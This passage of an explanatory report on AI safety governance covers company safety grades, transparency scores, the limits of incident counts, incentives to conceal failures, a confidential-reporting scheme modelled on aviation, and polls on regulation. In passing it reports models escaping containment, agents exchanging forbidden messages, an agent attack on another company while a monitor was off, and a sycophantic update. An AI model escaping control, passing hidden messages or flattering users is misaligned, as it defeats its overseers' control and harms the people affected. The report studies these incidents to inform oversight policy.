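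| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Small changes in these grades mean little. The institute added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so a grade could fall even if the company changed nothing. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also notes that several reviewers are known for their concern about advanced AI. The finding on promises to pause is more reliable than the grades, because anyone can compare the old frameworks with the new ones.

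Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. None of the four companies found to have weakened their promises seems to have responded directly to that finding. But in August Anthropic said that it was still committed to scaling up safely and that its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than three weeks earlier, Anthropic had disclosed its three cases of unauthorised access. A testing mistake contributed to them, so they do not refute Anthropic's claim, but they are a reason to want outside evidence for it.

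### Companies disclose less about their models

Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they publish about their main models. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) found that companies revealed least about their training data, the computing power they used and what happened after release.

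The rise in 2024 was real, because the eight developers scored in both years gained 19 points on average. The 18-point drop in 2025 is harder to interpret, because that edition had new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Part of the drop probably comes from a harder test and a different group of companies. Scores also varied widely among the 13 companies, with the best around 75 and the middle group around 35, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

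### What incident counts can show

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). This is a rise of 55%, but it does not show that AI became 55% more harmful. The number of recorded incidents depends on how many people use AI, how often it harms each of them, and what share of the harm anyone reports:

recorded incidents = users × harm per user × share reported

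Suppose the number of users grew by 50%, harm per user fell by 20%, and the share of harm reported rose by 30% because journalists had become more interested. Total reported harm would rise by 56% (1.5 × 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.56), even though AI had become safer for each user. These percentages are invented, but user growth of that size is realistic. ChatGPT went from about 500 million weekly users in April 2025 to 800 million in October.

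A database can show that a kind of harm exists, how it happens and which products were involved. A developer could have learned from one in 2024 that chatbots were encouraging suicidal users. To tell whether parental controls or a ban on minors reduced the harm, researchers would also need to know the number of users and the share of cases reported.

Comparisons between companies are even less reliable, because each company chooses how much to disclose. KQED reported that by late July 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment. Their rivals may have had such failures too, but a database that counted each of OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control would make OpenAI look far worse than those rivals.

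### Why disclosure can cost more than silence

Disclosure can also bring lawsuits. The Raines' lawyers quoted OpenAI's account of its sycophantic update, and California can use the company's admission that the monitor was not running before the Hugging Face attack. A competitor that never searched its records would not have made these admissions.

A company has a financial reason to hide a failure when discovery is unlikely. Suppose that disclosing the failure would cost $100 million in legal claims, while hiding it would cost $300 million if the truth came out. Hiding it is then cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is below one in three. That chance was high for the Hugging Face attack because the victim had logged thousands of the agents' actions and was already investigating. It is much lower for an incident that stays inside the developer's own systems.

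Governments can encourage developers to disclose problems by making discovery more likely, through audits and whistleblower protection, or by punishing concealment more heavily. They can also reduce the consequences of disclosure, as American aviation regulators do.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines.

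The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send NASA reports of mistakes and near misses. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports in a database. The FAA punishes violations but may not use the reports as evidence against the people who sent them.

A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can also avoid a penalty if the FAA learns of it another way. The violation must have been accidental, and the pilot must have had no other violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and it applies only to FAA penalties, so an injured passenger can still sue.

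A separate FAA programme covers companies. An airline that reports its own violation before the FAA learns of it, stops it immediately and agrees to a permanent fix can usually avoid a fine.

Critics object that such programmes shield negligence, and Southwest Airlines is a good example. In March 2007 Southwest told the FAA that it had missed mandatory crack inspections on 46 aircraft. It kept flying them for days, yet an FAA supervisor let it use the voluntary programme. The public learned of this when FAA inspectors spoke up. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine in 2008, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million the next year. The rules had required Southwest to stop the violation at once, so the fault lay mainly in how the FAA applied them. Still, a regulator that depends on companies' cooperation may be reluctant to enforce such conditions.

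A similar programme for AI would work best for near misses. OpenAI would have risked little by making a protected report in May 2026 about agents exchanging forbidden messages, and other developers could then have checked their own systems. The Hugging Face attack would not qualify for protection under rules like aviation's, because it harmed another company. OpenAI would still have had a reason to report the earlier warning sign, and Hugging Face could still have sued.

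Two features of aviation incident reporting are hard to copy. NASA receives reports from so many people that it can hide who sent each one, which would be much harder with only a handful of AI developers. Aviation also has a main national safety regulator, the FAA. If California promised not to penalise an AI developer for what it reported, Florida could still sue, so effective immunity would probably need an act of Congress. SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential but gives developers no immunity for filing them.

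Congress could limit the protection to near misses that a company reports promptly, and withdraw it if the company lets the same fault happen again. That would stop companies from avoiding penalties for repeated failures just by reporting each one. This seems a reasonable compromise, as long as people who are harmed keep their right to sue.

### Public support for regulation

Americans favoured AI regulation before most of these events. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 US adults, 80% preferred that the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% preferred that it develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

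In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 US adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Of those surveyed, 58% said "not far enough" and 21% said "too far". The gap between Pew's 58% and Gallup's 80% does not show growing support, because the questions differed. Gallup offered people "safety", which few would reject, while Pew asked them to judge what the government was likely to do.

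Pew has asked another question repeatedly, about whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited.

| Survey | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 38% |
| August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |

The large rise in concern came in the months after ChatGPT's release. Concern then barely changed between August 2024 and June 2025, although Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death made national news during that time. The case does not seem to have changed opinion much, at least on this broad question.

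All of these surveys came before the Raines' lawsuit, the Grok images and the attack on Hugging Face, so they cannot show how those events affected support for regulation. To measure that, pollsters would need to ask similar samples the same question again. They might find little change, because support was already so high. Disclosures may have more effect on how much people care about the issue, for example whether it affects their vote, which none of these questions measured.
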